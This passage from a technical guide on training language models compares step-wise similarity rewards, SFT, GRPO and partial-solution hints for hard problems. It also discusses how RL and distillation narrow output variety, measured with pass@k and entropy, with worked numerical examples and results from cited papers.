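A rollout that breaks the required format gets −1 whatever it contains. With one such rollout added to the three in the table, the advantages become +0.81, +0.66, +0.22 and −1.69, so the model mostly learns to follow the format. Once it always does, the advantages are calculated from only the three steps in the table. The short correct answer "x = 4" then gets an advantage of −1.37, and the score favours the expert's wording.

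SRL also drops prompts whose rollouts all score nearly the same, and keeps sampling until the remaining prompts fill a batch. Without this filter, GRPO would magnify tiny differences, because it divides by the standard deviation of the scores. Scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.80 and 0.81 would give advantages of −1, +1, −1 and +1, and the model might learn from trivial differences, such as the position of a comma.

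### What the results support

Deng and colleagues tested the models on AMC 2023, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and Minerva Math. They report seven scores, one for Minerva Math and two for each of the other benchmarks. Of those two, one comes from a single greedy answer per problem (taking the most likely token each time) and the other is averaged over 32 sampled answers.

The paper prints an average of 27.6 for SRL alone, but the seven scores it lists average 26.9. The other averages in the main table are correct. The mistake could be in one of the scores rather than in the average, since a greedy AMC score of 55.0 instead of 50.0 would give exactly 27.6. The table below uses 26.9. Its last column counts each benchmark once, using the 32-sample score where there is one.

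| Training | Average of seven scores | Each benchmark once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.6 | 25.6 |
| SFT on the full reasoning | 16.6 | 14.1 |
| SFT on the final solutions | 16.3 | 19.2 |
| RL with outcome reward | 24.5 | 26.1 |
| SFT on the final solutions, then outcome reward | 17.4 | 19.3 |
| RL with similarity to the whole solution | 25.9 | 26.3 |
| Partial solutions with outcome reward (R³) | 26.6 | 26.3 |
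| SRL without the filter | 24.7 | 25.1 |
| SRL | 26.9 | 27.1 |
| SRL, then outcome reward | 28.3 | 27.6 |

SFT clearly made the model worse. A model that the dataset's makers had trained on the same questions did worse still, at 11.7.

The advantage of SRL over other kinds of RL is much less certain. AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer raises a greedy score by 3.3 points and the seven-score average by about 0.5. The best recipe beats outcome reward by 3.8 points on the seven-score average, but by only 1.5 when each benchmark counts once. A 3-billion-parameter model also averaged higher with SRL followed by outcome reward (19.5) than with outcome reward alone (17.7) or before training (16.4).

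It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from scoring similarity. Without the filter, SRL did no better than the untrained model. R³, an older method, starts the model near the end of the expert's solution and gradually moves the starting point back to the beginning, rewarding only correct final answers. R³ came within 0.3 points of SRL on the seven-score average. Both methods show the model part of the expert's solution, which may matter as much as the similarity score.

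Like SFT, SRL never trains the model to continue from its own mistakes. It therefore makes sense to follow SRL with outcome-reward training, in which the model has to write whole solutions.

### Different data in the software test

Deng and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct to fix bugs in real software. Each step is a command, such as a search for a file, and the reward compares it with the expert's command. Training doesn't require running the project's tests, which saves a lot of time.

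On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports, the SRL model fixed 8.6% of the bugs end to end, compared with 4.2% for an SFT model and 3.2% for the untrained model. When told which files to edit, the models fixed 14.8%, 8.4% and 5.8%, respectively.

The SRL and SFT models learned from different data, although the paper calls the comparison direct and fair. SRL used 5,000 successful trajectories (records of an agent's commands and their results) that Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) had collected from Claude 3.7 Sonnet in *SWE-smith*. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained the SFT model on 491 trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. SRL therefore had about ten times as many examples and a newer teacher. In the end-to-end test, the SRL model fixed 43 bugs and the SFT model fixed 21. That gap is too large to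 be chance, but the difference in data could explain it.

Scores from other papers don't settle the question. SFT on SWE-smith trajectories brought the same base model to 15.2%, but with different software for browsing and editing the code. That software makes a big difference. The SFT model that fixed 4.2% of the bugs in Deng and colleagues' test had fixed 10.6% in its makers' setup. A fair test would run SFT on the same 5,000 trajectories and evaluate both models in the same setup.

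### The number of rollouts

Suppose the policy writes an acceptable output once in a million tries. The chance that it appears at least once in 16,000 rollouts, or 2,000 groups of eight, is:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^16,000 ≈ 1.6%

The number of rollouts needed for a 95% chance of at least one success is roughly 3 divided by the success rate. At a success rate of one in a million, that is about 3 million rollouts.

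Splitting the problem into steps can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose a solution has four steps and the policy gets each one right once in 30 tries, given correct earlier steps. On average, it needs 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 attempts to get all four right in the same attempt. If it practises each step separately, starting from the expert's previous steps, it needs an average of 4 × 30 = 120 attempts to get each one right once.

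Those 120 attempts are only enough to find the right steps, and learning them takes more attempts. But if training raises each step's success rate to one in two, a complete solution should appear about once in 16 tries, which is often enough to switch to an outcome reward. This assumes that the policy does as well when continuing from its own correct steps as from the expert's, which may be optimistic.

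In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a worst-case version of this advantage. For some combinations of model and reward, the number of samples ordinary RL needs grows exponentially with the length of the solution. RL that starts from parts of a correct solution needs only polynomially many, because it can learn the last part first and work backwards.

### What one score can teach

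A right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, and much less if nearly every sample is wrong. At a success rate of one in 1,000, it carries about 0.01 bits on average. A similarity score with 100 distinguishable levels could carry up to 6.6 bits. The earlier 300-token target, with a probability of 0.5 per token under the policy, contains 300 bits of information new to the policy.

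That comparison overstates the advantage of copying. If 5% of the policy's rollouts already have the right content, as in the earlier example, the content accounts for only about 4.3 of those bits. A right-or-wrong score at that success rate carries about 0.29 bits, so RL would need at least 15 rollouts to supply as much, and it can be competitive. But if the policy almost never produces the target's content, SFT provides far more information per example, as long as the policy can learn from it.

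Computation can be budgeted in a similar way. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, 2026) uses a common estimate of 2 operations per model parameter for each token generated and 6 for each token in a training update. On this estimate, generating eight rollouts and updating on them with GRPO takes about 11 times as much computation as one SFT pass over a target as long as one rollout. If all eight rollouts fail and the trainer skips the update, generating them still takes nearly as much computation as three SFT passes.

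For a success rate p, finding one success therefore costs as much as 1 ÷ (3p) SFT passes:

| Success rate | Rollouts for a 95% chance of a success | SFT passes for the cost of an average success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | about 60 | 7 |
| 1% | about 300 | 33 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 | 333 |
| One in a million | about 3 million | 333,000 |

In practice, the comparison is usually less favourable to RL, because generating text one token at a time uses hardware less efficiently than training does. SRL's rollouts are short but numerous. The software data gave 134,000 prompts, so one pass with eight rollouts per prompt would take more than a million.

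### When every rollout fails

The scorer is the first thing to check. Verma recommends looking at the variation within groups, the program that extracts answers and the format reward. A simple test is to run the expert's solution through the scorer, since anything less than full marks means the problem isn't the model.

Making the policy more random usually doesn't help. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. They separately tried adding a bonus for unpredictability and loosening the limit on how fast improbable tokens can become likely. Neither made noticeably more problems solvable, and in both cases the model's output became increasingly random. Rewarding the model for solving a problem at least once in several attempts was worse than ordinary RL.

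Easier problems are worth adding if they practise the skill the model is missing. They helped for Prakash and Buvanesh, whose easier maps required the same search as the hard ones. But when Qu and colleagues added mathematics problems that the model solved about 30% or 60% of the time, it ended up solving fewer of the hard ones. In a test with one hard and one easy problem, a closely related easy problem helped slightly, while an unrelated one slowed learning badly. They attribute this to *ray interference*, in which the model keeps improving on problems that already earn rewards and makes little progress on the rest.

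### Warming up with SFT

A short SFT phase can make successes common enough for RL to find them, as earlier experiments with small models showed. It works best when the model fails for a superficial reason. In *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025) started with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which fixed about 11% of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified and often wrote badly formatted commands. They ran it ten times on each training task, kept the 6,548 attempts that passed the tests, and fine-tuned it on those for one epoch, leaving out turns with format errors. This raised its score to about 20% before any RL.

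Training a model on its own successes doesn't always work. When Pan and colleagues added 868 successful attempts by their fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model to the 491 successful attempts from the teacher models, the score on an easier set of bugs fell from 15.3% to 8.7%.

Warming up on a teacher's solutions is riskier. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, it left the model at 17.4 after RL, compared with 24.5 for RL alone. Setlur and colleagues found that it made the model's choices much less varied, which left RL with little to explore. The share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts began to fall after about 100 RL updates. When Qu and colleagues warmed up a model on human-written solutions, it memorised them after many passes, and after only a few it couldn't write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

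Beliaev's warm-up raised accuracy on held-out hard problems slightly, from 30.1% to 33.1%, with the same total computation. It makes sense to keep the warm-up short, prefer text in the student's own style and compare the result with RL alone.

### Imitating only on failed prompts

The trainer can choose between SFT and RL for each prompt instead of running a separate warm-up. *SuperRL* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses RL if any rollout for a prompt earns a reward, and runs SFT on the demonstration if they all fail. As the model improves, it should need fewer demonstrations.

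Liu and colleagues trained on five mathematics datasets and tested each model on seven. SuperRL beat ordinary RL in 24 of the 35 combinations, lost in 10 and tied in one. Half of the losses came from training on LIMO, a set of 817 problems chosen for their difficulty. On LIMO's own test, accuracy was 37.0% with SuperRL and 44.1% with RL. On HiTab, a set of questions about tables, SuperRL scored 18.5%, compared with 30.0% for RL and 38.6% for SFT followed by RL.

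This is discouraging for anyone with a small set of very hard examples, because LIMO is the dataset most like theirs. The rule applies SFT to the prompts whose targets the model is least likely to be able to imitate. It looks more useful for a large, mixed dataset where the model fails on only some prompts.

In *Distill Where You Fail*, Han, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave their student model, Qwen3-1.7B, eight attempts at each of 57,000 mathematics problems. The student failed every attempt on about 9,000 of them, and the teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, solved about 2,000 of those every time. On-policy distillation on these 2,000 problems alone worked better than distillation on all 57,000.

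Their full method uses GRPO when at least one rollout succeeds. When they all fail, it does the following:

- The teacher scores the student's tokens, and the method gives those scores more weight on problems the teacher usually solves.
- Only tokens where the student is uncertain, or where the two models strongly disagree, affect the update.
- The student also trains with SFT on a correct solution by the teacher, because the teacher's scores on failed attempts are mostly negative.

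| Student and teacher | GRPO | GRPO plus distillation everywhere | GRPO plus help on failed prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, newer Qwen3-4B | 51.6% | 51.4% | 55.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, newer Qwen3-4B | 64.9% | 63.4% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-14B | 27.4% | 27.8% | 28.7% |

These are averages over four mathematics benchmarks. The gains are modest but consistent, and the method also beat GRPO on programming for all three pairs. Like ordinary on-policy distillation, it needs the teacher's token probabilities.

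### Starting from part of the solution

Another approach needs only finished texts. It puts the beginning of a correct solution in the prompt and rewards the model for reaching the right answer from there. The model trains only on its own continuations, not on the expert's tokens.

Setlur and colleagues tried this on 1,000 problems that a Llama-3.1-8B model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. They kept sampling from the model until they had one correct solution to each problem, so the model could solve these problems, but rarely. They cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, then trained on the resulting prompts and the original problems.

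With the same total computation, including the search for solutions, the model's accuracy was 45 percentage points higher on the original problems, and 12 points higher on AIME 2025, than that of a model trained with SFT followed by RL. Solutions from a Qwen model worked about as well as the Llama model's own.

Models trained only on problems with partial solutions improved on the original problems without them, though this took longer when the partial solutions were nearly complete. The models also came to use methods other than the expert's. On one problem, over half of the prompts mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and at first the model used it in about 90% of its continuations. As training went on, it used the theorem less and switched to a method that had initially appeared in under 2% of its continuations.

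Qu and colleagues think this transfer happens because reasoning models often go back over earlier steps, so a model continuing from a partial solution also practises situations it could reach alone. When they told the model not to repeat or rework the given steps, it solved more problems with a partial solution but fewer without one.

Their own method adds the beginning of a human-written solution to the prompt, using the shortest beginning that lets the model succeed at least once. It trains on equal numbers of prompts with and without this help. This raised accuracy on competition mathematics from 48% to as much as 58%.

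The right amount of help changes as the model improves, so Beliaev adjusts it during training to keep the success rate near 50%, where right-or-wrong rewards vary most. Suppose the model succeeded 70% of the time when it saw 60% of the solution, and now succeeds 60% of the time when it sees 50%. A straight line through those points reaches 50% success at 40% of the solution. The method moves toward 40% by at most 5 percentage points at a time, so it next shows the model 45% of the solution. It gives somewhat more help on harder problems, and withdraws all help over the last fifth of training.

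Beliaev compared this with other methods on Qwen3-1.7B, giving each the same amount of training computation:

| Training | MATH-500 | Held-out hard problems |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 57.8% | 22.8% |
| GRPO with 8 rollouts | 63.7% | 30.1% |
| GRPO with 16 rollouts | 64.2% | 31.7% |
| SFT warm-up, then GRPO | 64.7% | 33.1% |
| Fixed partial solutions | 65.4% | 36.2% |
| Partial solutions that shrink on a schedule | 67.4% | 36.8% |
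| Partial solutions adjusted to 50% success | 70.1% | 48.2% |

Doubling the number of rollouts barely helped, while adjusting the partial solutions helped a lot. The size of that second gain needs confirmation, because the budget leaves out the initial tests of how much help the problems need and Beliaev hasn't released the training code. Among the three Qwen3 sizes, the advantage over GRPO was largest for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, at 22 points, and smallest for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 9 points.

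If a program can check the final answers, giving the model partial solutions and rewarding correct final answers is simpler than SRL, because it doesn't require a measure of similarity. SRL makes more sense when checking answers is slow or impossible and the expert's work divides cleanly into steps. It also requires a model that can already follow the format and write a plausible next step.

### When to stop

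Partial solutions have limits too. Of the problems that Beliaev's model failed in all 16 attempts before training, the trained model solved only about 22% at least once in 16 attempts. A trainer who keeps sampling rollouts on the rest may never get a correct solution.

The rule below gives rough thresholds for that decision. They come from the arithmetic above, not from experiments, so they are starting points.

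1. Sample about 300 unaided attempts on each of a few dozen prompts. If the success rate is above 1%, ordinary RL is reasonable. Below that, one success costs more than 30 SFT passes over a target of the same length, so a longer SFT run should come first.
2. If SFT doesn't help either, show the model the first 75% of the solution and sample 60 more attempts. If it still never succeeds, its success rate even with that much help is probably below 5%. Leave that prompt out of RL, and look for an easier version of the target or a larger model.
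3. If it does succeed with help, train on partial solutions or single steps. Set the budget in advance, at no more than the cost of the best alternative, such as a larger student.
4. Test the model without help on held-out problems at regular intervals. If it has made no progress by halfway through the budget, stop. The exception is a run that started from nearly complete solutions, because Setlur and colleagues needed as many as 800 updates to see a measurable gain in that case.

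Similarity rewards need the same unaided test, with people judging the outputs if no program can judge them. A rising training reward isn't enough reason to continue. In one of Verma's runs, the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

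## Checking how much of the target's variety survives

A policy can become more accurate while losing most of the ways its teacher would have answered. In principle, SFT counteracts this loss because minimising forward KL spreads probability over everything the teacher writes. Reward maximisation doesn't encourage this spread, so a policy can stop producing outputs that score almost as well as the best one.

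### A teacher with three styles

Suppose a teacher solves geometry problems with algebra 50% of the time, with a diagram 30% of the time, and by working backwards from the answer 20% of the time. The student can reliably use only the first two methods. When it tries to work backwards, it succeeds once in ten attempts and otherwise writes a muddle, which the teacher would write only once in a million attempts.

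Under forward KL, the student does best by trying all three styles in the teacher's proportions. If it tried working backwards less often, it would give the teacher's examples of that style even lower probability, and forward KL barely penalizes its muddled attempts. Reverse KL does penalize them, so the student stops working backwards and splits its answers between the other two styles in the teacher's ratio of 5 to 3.

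A similarity reward behaves differently from both. Suppose the trainer compares each attempt with a randomly chosen solution by the teacher. Two solutions in the same style score 1.0, and two in different styles score 0.2. If the student blends two styles by setting up equations and then reading the answer off a sketch, its attempt scores 0.75 against a solution in either style.

| Student's output | Against algebra | Against a diagram | Against working backwards | Average |
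| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Algebra | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Diagram | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.44 |
| Blend | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.2 | 0.64 |

The blend has the highest average score, although the teacher never writes it. If it scored 0.65 against each style instead of 0.75, its average would be 0.56 and the policy would always use algebra. In both cases, the policy stops producing the diagrams.

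| What training minimises or maximises | Algebra | Diagram | Working backwards | Muddle | Blend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | 50% | 30% | 2% | 18% | 0% |
| Reverse KL | 62.5% | 37.5% | almost 0% | almost 0% | 0% |
| Average similarity | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The two KL directions differ here only because attempts at the third style produce muddled outputs. If the student could not attempt that style, minimizing either one would give 62.5% algebra and 37.5% diagrams.

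Real SFT keeps less variety than this example suggests. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several models that outputs become narrower after SFT. They attribute this to models neglecting rare patterns in the data and forgetting what they knew before. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) describes SFT runs in which the chance of success in one try kept improving while the chance of at least one success in many tries soon began to fall. Most datasets have only one target per prompt, which probably contributes to the loss of variety.

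### Measuring what is left

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a policy solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose a policy solves each of ten problems in 30% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@16 is 99.7%. If after training it always solves six of the problems and never solves the other four, pass@1 doubles to 60%, but pass@16 falls to 60%.

To estimate pass@k for one problem, a tester samples n attempts, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones:

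pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With two correct attempts out of ten, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or 78%.

A policy that writes the same correct proof 256 times gets a perfect pass@k score, so the tester also needs to count distinct solutions per prompt, for example by having a person or a model sort 16 outputs by method. The Shannon index, −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + …), accounts for how often each style appears, and its exponential is an effective number of styles. By this measure, the teacher has 2.8 styles, the reverse-KL student has 1.9, and the student that always writes the blend has 1.

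Counting different words is a poor substitute for measuring variety in meaning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that variety in meaning fell from about 3.4 effective kinds of answer per prompt to 1.8 over post-training, while one measure of variety in wording held steady or rose. On mathematics problems, 16 answers had hardly more variety in meaning than a single answer.

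### Where the teacher is uncertain

A third check is to look at individual tokens. In a worked solution, the teacher is nearly certain of most tokens, but at some points several continuations are reasonable. A student that is confident at those points has probably lost some of the teacher's ways of working through the problem.

Jin, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, measured how much of the teacher's variety survives ordinary on-policy distillation, which minimises reverse KL on the student's own attempts. They counted tokens with an entropy of at least 1.0, which is about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely tokens. These made up 18.5% of tokens for the teacher, Qwen3-8B, and 6.8% for the student, Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

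Their remedy, from March 2026, keeps reverse KL for every token and adds forward KL for the roughly 15% to 20% of tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. To save memory, it compares the two models only on the teacher's 16 most likely tokens.

| Student | Gain in average accuracy (points) | Gain in pass@8 (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B-Base | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 1.0 | 2.4 |
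| Qwen3-4B-Base | 1.8 | 5.1 |

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with ordinary on-policy distillation. The 5.1-point gain is less reliable than it looks, because about two thirds of it comes from solving seven extra problems on three small competitions.

Comparing the new method with a bonus for high entropy is more informative. The bonus kept the student's entropy about as high, but the student scored lower on most measures and matched the teacher less closely where the teacher was uncertain. A student can be uncertain in the wrong places, so a tester should compare it with the teacher at each position rather than rely on average entropy.

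### Trading precision for coverage

The α-divergences are a continuous family that runs from forward KL, as α approaches 0, to reverse KL, as α approaches 1. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) used this family in *Whatever Remains Must Be True* to choose how much variety to keep.

Their target is the starting model with its wrong answers filtered out, so correct answers keep their relative probabilities. Each attempt earns:

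reward = (target probability ÷ policy's probability)^(1 − α) − 1

They cap the reward at 10 to keep training stable. A wrong answer has a target probability of zero and gets a reward of −1. Suppose a correct proof has a probability of 0.2 under the target but only 0.02 under the policy. With α at 0.25, its reward is 4.6, while a correct proof whose probability already matches the target gets 0. With α at 0.999, the two rewards are 0.002 and 0, so the reward depends almost entirely on whether the proof is correct.

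They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs for the proof checker Lean and tested it on 200 held-out problems.

| Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO with a strong KL penalty | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| GRPO with a bonus for unlikely correct proofs | 67.7% | 86.0% |
| RL on pass@k itself | 55.9% | 87.5% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
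| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

GRPO made the model much more reliable, but the untrained model matched it when both had 16 attempts per problem. GRPO also cut the Shannon index of the lemmas used in proofs from 4.14 to 2.60, equivalent to going from 63 equally common lemmas to 13, and on one problem the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times.

The trade-off between precision and coverage is clear. The lead in coverage is less clear, because the top score of 88.5% is only two problems above RL on pass@k and four above no training. All of these results come from one model and one kind of task.

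### Does RL narrow a policy by its nature?

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, say that maximizing expected return makes RL collapse onto fewer outcomes. RL reinforces an output in proportion to its current probability, so the more common of two equally good outputs gains probability faster, even with better exploration.

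Suppose a policy writes one correct solution 30% of the time, another 20% of the time, and fails otherwise, so its successes split 60 to 40. If each output has its own logit and training follows the exact gradient, the split reaches about 83 to 17 when failures have dropped to 1%, and 97 to 3 when they have dropped to one in 10,000. Sinha and colleagues call this collapse inevitable, but with equal rewards it slows as failures disappear, because the advantages shrink towards zero. A run that stops early enough therefore keeps both solutions.

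Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, prove a related result for GRPO and two similar algorithms. They group solutions into the same strategy if an update that makes one more likely also makes the others more likely. Under their assumptions about learning rate and solution length, training soon puts nearly all the probability on one strategy per problem. They also prove that a fixed KL penalty can't prevent this if the best strategy's reward lead is large enough relative to the penalty's weight.

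That condition is about settings, and it brings their position close to the other side of the dispute. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) ask what the policy would look like if training succeeded perfectly. The earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty of weight β implies that training multiplies the ratio of two outputs' probabilities by exp(difference in reward ÷ β).

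If two outputs have equal rewards, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same for any β, so a rare correct answer stays rare compared with a common one. If the rewards differ by 0.1 and β is 0.001, a common setting, the better output becomes about 10⁴³ times more likely relative to the other. A larger β or a smaller difference in reward can leave both outputs common, so in their view the usual combination of rewards and penalty weights causes the narrowing, not the direction of the KL.

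Similarity rewards are awkward because they rarely give two good outputs exactly the same score. In the three-style example, the blend scores 0.04 higher than algebra. This difference multiplies the blend's odds against algebra by 1.5 when β is 0.1, and by about 2 × 10¹⁷ when β is 0.001.

The experiments suggest that the end point doesn't fully explain the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-3B the same reward for writing 1 or 2. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which it already preferred. According to the formula, the starting ratio should have survived. Unless the model hardly ever wrote 2 at the start, the feedback loop that Sinha and colleagues describe probably contributed.

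Variety can also collapse because the model is limited. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a right-or-wrong reward gives the same score to a policy that repeats one correct answer as to one that produces many. A weak KL penalty favours the varied policy, but only if the model can represent a policy that is both varied and always right. In Dymetman's example with three correct answers, one policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the original mix of correct answers, while another is right 98% of the time but gives the same answer in 88% of its outputs. If these are the only choices, the second policy scores higher overall whenever β, the weight of the KL penalty, is below about 0.064.

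Some of the narrowing also comes from training details that a trainer can change. In one common failure, entropy falls from 0.4 to below 0.05, which Verma attributes to the clipping rule. The first fix is to raise the rule's upper limit from 20% to 28%. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) instead attributes the narrowing to noise that builds up over long runs.

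Plain reward maximisation therefore inherently narrows a policy, but how much depends on the penalty, the gaps between rewards, the model and the length of the run.

### Lost solutions and new ones

Researchers also disagree about whether RL adds solutions or only makes existing ones more likely. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a model got wrong before a short RL run and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts.

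However, a policy can learn to solve new problems even while its pass@256 falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a problem solved in one of eight rollouts has an estimated pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise the figure but can still narrow the policy. In their runs, the trained model solved some problems that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it failed all 256 attempts at a larger number that the original had solved. When they updated only on problems with no successes, which only makes wrong attempts less likely, pass@256 on hard benchmarks rose above the original model's.

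Much of the loss in coverage came late in training. Between the 5th and 20th passes over the data, pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%, while pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes RL on a trillion-parameter model, reports that pass@1024 rose early and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept climbing. A trainer who saves checkpoints and measures both pass@1 and pass@k at a large k can stop before losing a lot of coverage for very little gain in precision.

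### When one correct answer is enough

Preserving the target's variety often doesn't matter. For example, someone who asks for a working program needs only one, not a sample of everything a programmer might have written.

In *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, Joshi, Li and colleagues (2026) study when maximum likelihood, the principle behind SFT, is good enough in this case. Each training question comes with one of possibly millions of correct answers, and the learner succeeds if it gives any correct answer to a new question.

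It works if the teacher's way of answering belongs to a small known set of policies. With N candidate policies, m demonstrations and a teacher who is always right, the error rate is at most 6 × ln(2N ÷ δ) ÷ m, with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 candidates, 1,000 demonstrations and δ of 5%, this bound is about 6%.

Maximum likelihood can fail if all we know is that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a small set. Suppose every question has the possible answers 0 and 1, and there are two candidate rules. Under the first, only 0 is correct, and under the second, both are. If the first rule is the true one, every demonstration is a 0. But both rules fit those demonstrations, so maximum likelihood doesn't rule out answering 1 on new questions. More demonstrations don't help if nearly all the test questions are new.

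Maximum likelihood can still fail when it is restricted to one policy per rule, which picks evenly among the answers the rule accepts. Suppose the true rule accepts 101 answers, a false one accepts 100, and they share only the answer that the teacher always gives. The false rule's policy gives that answer a probability of 1/100 and the true rule's policy gives it 1/101, so maximum likelihood picks the false rule's policy. That policy is right only 1% of the time, because just one of its 100 answers is correct.

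Joshi and colleagues give a different learner whose error shrinks in proportion to ln(number of rules) ÷ m, however many correct answers there are. It isn't designed to match the teacher's distribution, which is impossible in this setting. The result shows that a learner can lose the teacher's variety without losing accuracy. However, the paper proves only that likelihood training can fail, not that SFT on a real language model usually does, and its learner isn't RL with a similarity reward.

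Variety still matters for a single-answer task if the user can check many attempts, as with Lean proofs, or if more RL will follow, because RL works by comparing different attempts.

### When the distribution is the target

For other tasks, the model has to learn the spread of answers. Suppose 60% of the people in a survey agree with a statement and 40% disagree, and a trainer wants a model to simulate them. Rewarding the model for matching one randomly chosen person at a time favours always agreeing, because that matches 60% of the time, whereas agreeing 60% of the time matches only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

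Loss of variety is also a problem in fiction, where repeated requests for a story should produce different stories. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* found that the answers of a model's instruction-tuned version became uniform in stance as well as form on creative tasks and questions about values, while a version trained to reason kept more disagreement among its answers. For such tasks, a tester should compare the distribution of the model's outputs with the teacher's, because scoring each output separately can't detect lost variety.

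### Remedies and what they cost

With several references per prompt, the trainer can reward the best match instead of the average. In the three-style example, algebra and diagrams then both score 1.0 and the blend scores 0.75. This requires more targets, and it removes the blend but gives the policy no reason to keep both algebra and diagrams.

A KL penalty preserves the variety of the starting policy, which may not match the teacher's. In the Lean experiment, the strong penalty kept six more points of coverage than plain GRPO but lost nine points of precision. The effect on performance varies greatly by task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) compares a strong penalty with replaying correct solutions from earlier in training. On one task, the penalty kept far more variety and had a slightly higher pass@8 (83% against 80%). On another, pass@8 was 21% with the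 penalty and 82% with replay. *ARMOR* (2026) reports that a heavier penalty shrinks reverse KL sharply but forward KL much more slowly, so the policy can stay close to its starting point in reverse KL, which the penalty measures, and still lose some of its solutions.

Mixing in SFT keeps the teacher's rarer styles in the training signal, but the student again writes muddled text when it can't imitate one of them. Jin and colleagues tried a related mixture with forward KL, and their 1.7-billion-parameter student got worse as the share of teacher-written text grew. Its pass@8 on AIME 2024 was 23% with no teacher-written text and 10% when half the text was teacher-written. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues had more success in an older experiment, *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024). They added a term to the SFT loss that makes each token's probability reflect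 its effect on later tokens. Their models did as well as or better than ordinary SFT on the tasks and wrote more varied outputs, and they didn't have to generate any text during training.

The most direct remedy is to score a set of outputs together. The feature matching described earlier does this by penalising rollouts for being close to the others. Sinha and colleagues instead divide each output's reward by the share of the group that is of the same kind. If six of eight rollouts solve the problem with algebra and one solves it with a diagram, each algebra solution's reward of 1 becomes 1 ÷ 0.75, or about 1.3, and the diagram's becomes 1 ÷ 0.125, or 8. In theory, the policy eventually produces each kind of output in proportion to its original reward, so rewards of 0.5 for algebra and 0.3 for diagrams would reproduce the teacher's ratio.

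Someone has to decide which outputs count as the same kind, which is easy for a final answer and hard for an essay. Groups must also be large enough to include rare kinds. A style that the policy uses 20% of the time is missing from about 17% of groups of eight. Every output keeps a share in proportion to its reward, so anything unwanted must get a reward of zero. With the average-similarity scores from the three-style example, the blend would still make up 38% of the outputs if the policy wrote only algebra, diagrams and blends.
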